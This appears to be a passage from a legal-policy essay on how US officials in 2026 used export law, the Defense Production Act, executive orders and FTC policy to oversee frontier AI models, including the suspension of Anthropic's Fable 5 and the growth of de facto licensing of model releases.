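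At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, had done the technical assessment.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. It also argued that a minor bypass did not justify recalling such a widely used model, because nobody can yet build a model that resists every bypass, and requiring every developer to do so would prevent all releases.

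Anthropic later published test results to support its view that the bypass was minor. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Because a Chinese model could already write the code, an order that kept Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence agencies would do little to stop them from getting it.

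Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces this disagreement to a policy choice. Officials can restrict a model only when it gives an adversary more than other available tools do, or whenever it has a dangerous capability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's argument depends on the narrower standard. The broader one covers nearly every frontier model, but there is a serious case for it, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread and proof that it was new may come too late. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes a similar case for the government, that officials who fear a bypass will expose dangerous capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

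Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass gave nobody a new capability, but weaker evidence about the next one. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A short suspension to find out whether Amazon's method went further was a defensible precaution. But the risk of a future bypass existed when Anthropic launched the model and still existed when Lutnick let it return, so it can't explain why access was unacceptable only in between.

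Some observers suspected another motive. Hegseth, who had excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in March, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of serving military intelligence in certain countries.

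Before Commerce can use section 4817 to identify a technology as "emerging", it must follow a procedure that includes consulting other agencies and giving public notice. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one. That may be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817.

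Applying either provision also assumes that Anthropic was exporting a controlled item. A model's weights are the best candidate, because someone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, much as someone with a blueprint can build the machine. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use some *other* item, and Lutnick did not name any such item. The definition does mention "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before the word could have referred to a chatbot.

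Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology. A Just Security article on model outputs gives the example of a user in a restricted country who prompts an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The code could plainly be information needed to make a controlled item, and the developer would be sending it abroad.

This theory fits the law much better than one about the whole model, but it supports a much narrower order. An answer that explains how to bake bread contains no controlled technology, so Commerce could at most have required Anthropic to block or license dangerous answers, which Anthropic's safeguards already tried to block. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not mention individual answers, and that the bureau has excluded merely potential access from what counts as a release.

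### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

The order applied to a lawyer in Paris, a French student in Boston and a French engineer working on Claude at Anthropic's San Francisco office, but the legal case is different for each.

The engineer may work directly with the weights, so giving her access is probably a release of technology and therefore a deemed export. This is the order's strongest application, if the weights are controlled at all. It was also perhaps the least sensible, since foreign researchers were, as Rozenshtein points out, among the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

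The student types a question and receives text, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, nor does theoretical access. For a deemed export, the foreign person must actually learn the technology. On that view, Commerce had no authority to stop the student from using Fable 5.

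Sending the model itself to the lawyer in Paris would be an export even without a "release", but Anthropic sent her only the model's answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. Commerce could have changed its position, since an opinion is only guidance. But Lutnick neither withdrew the opinions nor explained why they no longer applied, and a judge would be reluctant to let officials punish a company for following them.

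In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control foreigners' remote access to items subject to export rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take it as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. The bill suggests as much but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt. The cloud opinions are better evidence, since they show how the bureau read the law before it wanted to apply that law to a model.

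The government's best reply is that a foreign intelligence service wants what a model can do and has little use for the file if it can rent access to the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays at home. This is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but in making the argument the government also concedes that the current law was built around possession.

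Harvard Law Review raises another defence for Anthropic, the exemption for published software that the public can freely obtain. This defence is harder to combine with Anthropic's main argument, which would be that its users never receive the model. A model that nobody receives is difficult to describe as published. The exemption works far better for a developer that puts its weights online. Foreigners could therefore freely download an open model while officials tried to stop them from sending questions to a closed one.

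Lutnick's letter demanded a licence for *exports* of the models. If answering a prompt is not an export, as the weakness of the theory suggests, the letter did not forbid Anthropic to go on answering prompts. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the department, made this point in a post that Gizmodo quotes, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model directly.) On that reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running, but it would have been relying on a legal argument while under threat of prosecution, and it had an hour and a half to decide.

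### The distillation argument

Commerce could argue that access to a model eventually transfers the technology. In *distillation*, a developer sends a trained model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied abilities from Claude this way, so the company would struggle to deny the risk in court.

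Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and then convert it into *object code*, which computers run. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from the object code. But the deemed-export rule covers only source code, so sharing a program doesn't count as releasing its source. By the same reasoning, answering a question shouldn't count as releasing the model just because distillation is possible.

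The comparison works better for the student in Boston than for the lawyer in Paris, because sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, the better answer is that distillation leaves the original model where it is. The foreign laboratory ends up with a different model, with its own weights, that imitates some of the first one's behaviour. Commerce might reply that the original model's answers are information needed to produce the new one. That would matter only if the new model were a controlled item, and in June 2026 the bureau was not enforcing its only listing for models.

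Distillation also requires a great many prompts. Preventing it might justify a licence requirement for accounts that send millions of prompts in a suspicious pattern, or for named laboratories, but it does not explain why a Canadian paralegal needed a licence to summarise a contract.

### A rule about named countries

Lutnick used section 744.22, despite its list of countries, to restrict people from everywhere, including close allies.

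He could defend this by pointing to diversion. Smugglers often send goods to an embargoed country through a third one, and a Chinese intelligence officer can similarly reach an American website through a server in Paris or a friend's account in Canada. Anthropic already did not sell Claude in China or Russia, so an order limited to those countries would have changed little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

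But the same officer could also use an American's account, and the letter did not cover Americans. If a general risk of diversion were enough to cover the whole world, the list of countries in section 744.22 would have no effect. The bureau may also use the provision only for "specific" exports, and it is hard to call every transfer of two models to every foreigner specific. Lutnick also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

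Commerce had firmer options. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know the threshold, and put such models in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. This would solve the problem of the models being unlisted, but the bureau would still need a new reading of "export" or a new statute to control remote access. Harvard Law Review also considers sanctions law, which already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which could well include a chatbot's answers.

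The June theory holds up for people who handle the weights and could hold up for particular dangerous answers, but it is weak for ordinary users, who were nearly everyone the shutdown affected. As Phillips-Robins wrote in making the broader objection, export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, built its platform on Fable 5 and sued over the order on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that the model and its answers were informational materials.

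The suit would have been difficult even with good arguments about the meaning of "export". Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, which normally let courts strike down unreasoned decisions. A challenger therefore has to show that officials plainly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. *Loper Bright* might also help less than usual, because the justices based that decision on the same Act.

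No judge ruled on these questions, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to remedy, though Legion could have argued that the dispute was not over because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

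The threat remains useful to the government even without a ruling. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether officials could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary scheme for sharing models before release. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer planning a launch has to take that into account, even if its lawyers think the government would lose in court.

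### The November rule on remote access to chips

Chip controls had a gap much like the one Lutnick tried to close for models. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still use them over the internet by renting them in a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November.

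An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. Those are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites.

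The rule also applies after the chips have arrived, so if a data centre in Europe starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold two years later, its operator needs a licence for that change of use. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt. Separately, the bureau now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies that report their shipments.

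The bureau attached the licence to the chip itself, which physically crosses a border, and then asked what the buyer would do with it, so it did not have to decide that renting a chip is an export. End-use rules have worked that way for decades, which makes the new control easier to defend than the June letter, although Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. The bureau also published the text and a numerical threshold, and it will take comments until 19 January 2027, though the rule already applies.

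None of the changes that the bureau and Morrison Foerster describe requires a licence for access to a model. The November rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which the bureau confirms it never enforced, and deletes the export classification number for model weights. American export law therefore no longer has a listing made for frontier models. The rule may prevent a Chinese company from renting a thousand H100s in Malaysia, but it does not stop the company from subscribing to an American model trained on a hundred thousand of them.

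### China's draft list

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state media outlet Global Times, says the draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one. Of the 40, 23 concern AI.

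China's proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government work. The bans depend on a system's training data or whom it serves, whereas the American rule of January 2025 depended on the computing power used to train a model. The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

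The draft also settles the question that Lutnick's letter left open, but in the opposite direction. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would be exporting a model containing restricted technology if it deployed the model overseas, but not if it let foreigners use it through an API. That distinction is much easier for companies to follow, because a developer knows whether it has put a copy of its model on a server abroad, whereas Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

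The drawback is that the rule would ignore everything a foreigner can do through an API, including distillation and cyberattacks. Chinese officials can tolerate that more easily while their main worry is losing technology. The Americans who drafted the June letter also worried about what users would do with the answers, which a rule based on the model's location does not address.

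## Executive powers used in place of a licensing statute

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before it releases a frontier model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a similar requirement on two Anthropic models for eighteen days. Under other powers, President Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump invited them to show such models to the government before release.

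### The power to demand information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could get private industry to supply the military. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president make companies prioritize government orders over other customers' orders, Title III funds loans and subsidies, and Title VII contains various other powers. The Act originally defined "national defense" as military and atomic energy work. Congress has since added energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and disaster preparation, as Mehra recounts in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025).

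Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president can also use it to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine or up to a year in prison. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence suppliers. The bureau last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

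In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used section 705 more ambitiously. It required developers of powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until Commerce set its own threshold, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters also had to report them.

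Commerce had begun requiring reports by the end of January 2024 but published almost nothing about them. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would require companies to report every quarter, including on training runs planned for the next six months. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump took office.

Under these rules, a developer planning a very large training run would have told Commerce about it in advance and later handed over the test results. Commerce could have asked follow-up questions. But the order gave it no power to stop the training run or the release.

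### Production, restriction and the reporting duty

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists objected that the Act is meant to increase production, not restrict it. Mehra, who makes the fullest version of this argument, says the president may demand information only to administer the Act, which aims to keep essential goods available for defence. Presidents have used it for minerals, vaccines and ventilators, all of which were scarce or at risk of becoming so. AI was not scarce, and its market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. Mehra concludes that Biden was gathering information for future regulation, and suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine.

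In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues reject the objection, arguing that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as moulding its parts. In 2018 the bureau used section 705 to study the suppliers of the C-17, a military transport aircraft, and devoted more than ten pages to their spending on physical and computer security.

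The reply is stronger than the objection, partly because a reporting duty restricts developers very little. A developer could have told Commerce that its model gave useful advice on biological weapons and released it the next day. The order's stated aim for the reporting requirement was also the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which at least concerns supply. The vaguer aims that Mehra criticises, such as reducing bias, come from other parts of the order.

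The government would have had more trouble defending a reporting duty with no end date. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that earlier surveys captured an industry at one moment, whereas AI developers had to report on an "ongoing basis". When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners. But section 705 expressly gives the president discretion, and judges still respect such grants after *Loper Bright*. A court would probably have upheld a survey of AI developers but scrutinized an open-ended reporting system much more closely.

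Even Mehra would let a president demand some of this information if there were a clear link to defence, an identifiable threat and a concrete military or security need. She thinks courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

The objection has more force against Title I. Bullock and colleagues say officials could use it to build a partial licensing system, by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or by ordering other companies to put different work first. That would use a law meant to promote production to prevent it. Allocating chips this way would also revive a power that no administration has used since the Cold War.

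### A revoked order and an expiring statute

No court ruled on the reporting duty, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could restore the duty with another order if the Act is still in force.

The Defense Production Act's authorities have become uncertain. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, they lapsed in October and November 2025. In December Congress extended them to September 2026. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports that agencies could not award new contracts with priority ratings during the gap. Section 705 also lapsed, so a reporting duty that relied on it would have lost its legal basis for those weeks.

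A stopgap funding bill again moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date, from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law in early September after both chambers passed it by large margins (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). A House committee approved a five-year renewal by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The renewal would limit the Title I priority power to declared emergencies and disasters.

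The Trump administration has not revived the reporting duty for AI. It has used the Act to increase mineral and energy production, and in October 2026 it turned to petrol and diesel, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

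### A forecast from 2024

Bullock and colleagues published their survey in July 2024, when Commerce was still collecting reports. They asked how far existing powers could go towards a system in which the government tracks and licenses AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. They rated how likely officials were to use each power, using words instead of percentages to avoid false precision.

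| Power | Rating in July 2024 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, information power | Already in use; reasonably likely to be used further | President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025. The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. |
| Defense Production Act, priorities and subsidies | Reasonably likely | The administration used the Act for minerals and energy, not to license models. |
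| Export rules | Already in use; likely to be used further | Commerce restricted two Anthropic models for eighteen days in June 2026. In November it tightened chip rules and deleted its unenforced listing for model weights. |
| Emergency economic powers | Already in use; may be used further | The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the statute does not authorise tariffs. Commerce used export law, not this statute, against foreign renting of chips. |
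| Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely | President Trump required political neutrality from models that agencies buy. GSA proposed a contract clause but had not made it final. |
| Section 5 | Unlikely for licensing; may be used for tracking | The FTC pursued false claims about AI products and cut back its unfairness cases. |

The survey by Bullock and colleagues was most accurate on export rules. It identified is-informed letters as a quick way to impose a licence requirement, and Commerce sent one to Anthropic two years later. The survey was also right about the FTC, which can enforce Section 5 and can also order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, the commission used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots.

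The Defense Production Act, which they placed first, dropped out of AI policy once Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order, took office. They were right that agencies would use funding conditions, but they expected contracts that barred developers from releasing advanced models without a safety review. In 2026 the Pentagon instead used its buying power against Anthropic's own limits.

The ratings are too vague to score precisely, since "reasonably likely" fits many outcomes. In their survey, Bullock and colleagues gave "no" as the short answer to whether existing powers could provide full oversight. They expected a complete system to need substantial new legislation, and they thought a licensing programme for a major new technology should almost never come from the executive branch alone.

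### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual abilities to find and exploit software flaws. He had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, says that he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model (TechTarget, 2026), while the final order allows up to 30.

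*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building will be covered. If it will be, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

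The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as the period before public release, but the public might have to wait considerably longer.

The order's definition covers only cyber capabilities. If a new model were no better than its rivals at hacking but far better at designing pathogens, the NSA would have no reason under the order to designate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

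Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major models before and after release. The order gave the NSA a central role, added a classified threshold and let the government help decide who gets a model early. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds "significant institutional architecture".

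Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they can still use another law, as Commerce did with its export letter ten days later. A developer could not have enforced the clause in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights against the government.

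### A request, a secret framework and an accord

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export letter. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites these events as evidence that officials now approve releases.

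The Center, a liberal think tank, also says the administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are not independent.

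On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The accord also applies to current systems, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explained in November in *What's In A Name?* On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

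The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but one that advertised an audit it never had could face a deception case. A licensing statute might require outside audits as a condition of a licence, but here companies accept them without such a statute or the protections that would normally come with one.

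### Whether this is licensing

A *licence* in the ordinary sense is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The Administrative Procedure Act defines the word more broadly, to include a permit, an approval or any "other form of permission" from an agency. Drug regulation is an example. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Congress set the standard for approval, which includes substantial evidence that the drug works. If the agency refuses, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

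The framework for AI does not prohibit releasing a model by default. A developer that ignores Executive Order 14409 and releases its model breaks no rule. The administration is therefore right that the framework is not a licensing system by the ordinary definition.

Under the order, the NSA's director decides only whether a model is covered, and nobody has the job of approving its release. In practice, officials have still decided when the public could use particular models. The Commerce Secretary stopped and then restored access to Fable 5, and the administration agreed to the general release of GPT-5.6 before it happened. Officials published no standard for either decision. The test for coverage is classified, and a developer can't learn from a model's coverage what would make it safe enough to release.

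The developer also has nowhere to appeal. The order gives it no enforceable rights, and if it delays a launch at the government's request, it has no formal decision to challenge. If officials use export law instead, their decisions are exempt from the usual judicial review under an exception Congress wrote into that law.

A licence also protects its holder, who can rely on it until the authority revokes it through a known procedure. Officials had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5, yet Commerce restricted it three days after its launch. A developer that takes part in the voluntary review therefore does what a licence applicant does but does not get a licence holder's protection.

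"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6 and, while the export letter was in force, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is less certain that the term fits the whole industry, because the evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and a framework that outsiders have not read could turn out to be mild. The export letter probably influenced OpenAI, but the company described its limited release as part of its continuing engagement with the government. Even so, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warned that the threat of sudden export controls "places significant risk around nonparticipation", and suggested that cooperating might work better than suing.

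The administration presents the arrangement as a partnership. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order will strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. JURIST reports that officials contrast their work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what they call Biden's top-down approach. The security case for early access is good, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, a few weeks' notice lets defenders repair them before attackers get the same tool. Officials also have a sensible reason to keep the tests secret, since a published test would show attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to pass it.

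That argument doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who makes each decision, how long it may take and how a developer can contest it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use the secrecy to give one political party early access to a model, or to hold back a rival of a company his family had invested in. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but published rules would make such abuses easier to detect. The administration's dispute with Anthropic also gives developers some reason to worry about unequal treatment. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with disclosure and judicial review.

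By contrast, Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release powerful models. The two criticisms are compatible because the order places no duty on a developer that refuses to take part, but officials who dislike a particular release can still turn to export law.

### Regulation by the president

In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman treat Biden's rules for AI developers as part of a larger change, in which presidents increasingly regulate parts of the economy themselves, using broad powers that Congress gave directly to them. Presidents can do this faster than agencies because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't bind them and they can settle disagreements between departments. Courts also tend to defer more to a president than to an agency, especially on foreign affairs and national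 security.

Meyer and Sitaraman give several reasons for the growing use of executive powers in place of legislation. Congress is deadlocked, and both left and right have adopted expansive theories of presidential power. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made ambitious agency rules harder to defend, which makes the president's own powers more attractive. The line between foreign and domestic policy has also blurred, so a president can regulate American companies with powers meant for foreign affairs and emergencies. They conclude that the result is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

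The AI cases support Meyer and Sitaraman on transparency. Commerce published almost no details of the reports it collected in 2024 and sent its export letter to Anthropic in confidence, and the current administration has kept the voluntary framework secret. The cases also give them some support on accountability, since no judge ruled on the reporting duty, the export letter or the GPT-5.6 request. But the courts may now be less deferential than they suggest. Six justices ruled against the president in *Learning Resources*, a case about an emergency statute with obvious foreign-policy uses.

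In Executive Order 14409, President Trump did not cite a particular statute or impose any duty on developers. The order's pressure on companies comes largely from an export law that the Commerce Department administers. If that law turned out not to cover access to a model, officials would lose much of their leverage over developers that refused to cooperate.

Presidents act faster than Congress. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the president signed his order in June, and officials reportedly finished the framework in August. Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress by the start of 2025, of which only a handful had become law, mostly as parts of larger bills that promoted AI research. A statute that took two years to pass might also set its threshold for models no longer in use. Some members of Congress have since introduced bills to replace the framework, but a model that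 can break into hospital networks could do harm before any of them passes.

Speed is a good reason to let a president act first, but a much weaker reason to leave the rules unpublished months later, once the emergency has passed and officials have had time to write them. Executive action is also easier to undo. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, and the next president could end the 2026 framework just as quickly. Congress does not always provide stability either, since it let the Defense Production Act lapse in 2025 and has since renewed it for months at a time.

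## Coherence: what happens when the borrowed laws conflict

An AI company may have to obey federal statutes, agency regulations, contract clauses and the laws of every state where it has customers. Different officials wrote these rules for different problems, often decades apart. The rules are *coherent* to the extent that a company can obey all those that apply to the same conduct, and that they serve compatible aims. Rules can have conflicting aims even when it is possible to obey them all. For example, a government can subsidise tobacco farmers and pay for campaigns against smoking without forcing anyone to break a law, but each programme partly offsets the other.

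Laws in force at the same time can conflict, as when one federal agency penalises what another encourages. State law can conflict with federal law, in which case the Constitution gives federal law priority. Policy can also become inconsistent over time. In 2021 FTC staff advised companies to test their algorithms for discrimination by race and sex. In July 2026 the commission proposed to treat as deceptive some of the changes a company might make after such a test.

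Conflicts become more likely as legal regimes multiply, because each one can clash with every other. Four regimes make six pairs, and eight make 28. Most pairs never clash because the two regimes rarely govern the same act, as with export rules and lending rules. But three laws can conflict even when no two of them do, and eight regimes contain 56 groups of three. Suppose one law requires employers to test their hiring software for racial disparities, a second requires employers who know of a disparity to remove it, and a third forbids them to change software because of its racial results. An employer can obey any two of these laws, but not all three if the test finds a disparity.

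### The order against state AI laws

No federal statute broadly bars states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Republicans left a similar measure out of a defence bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to limit state AI laws using existing executive powers.

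The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws were to lose certain federal grants "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", National Law Review reports. The order also set up a Justice Department task force on state laws and called for a proceeding at the Federal Communications Commission. The FTC had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models", according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). That explanation was also due within 90 days, but the FTC released its proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late.

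### Accuracy as a consumer's expectation

In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies, by marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, promise "explicitly and implicitly" the best answers the technology allows. People rely on that promise. The law firm Steptoe, in its summary of the reasoning, notes one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, users accept answers without checking them. The FTC concludes that reasonable consumers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal is probably deceiving them.

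The company's motive is no defence, whether it wants to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts, respond to public pressure or comply with a state law. Ordinary mistakes (hallucinations) do not count as steering. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its goals, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that one "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

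There is a sound consumer-protection case against a chatbot secretly trained to recommend its owner's investments, because it would mislead people who asked for neutral advice. Deciding what counts as accurate is harder. A hiring model trained on past decisions may be very good at predicting whom managers used to choose and poor at predicting who will do the job well. If a developer removes a racial disparity from its scores, they may become less accurate predictions of managers' choices and more accurate predictions of job performance.

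The FTC also claims that some state laws are invalid. It accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but argues that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts recognise such a conflict mainly when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to the federal law's purpose.

Courts have let the FTC override state law before, but narrowly. In the 1980s creditors challenged its Credit Practices Rule, which banned some harsh debt-collection methods that certain states allowed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule because the commission had confined it to direct conflicts, according to IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* The rule was a binding regulation, whereas a policy statement is guidance. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what Section 5 overrides.

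### Colorado's act and its replacement

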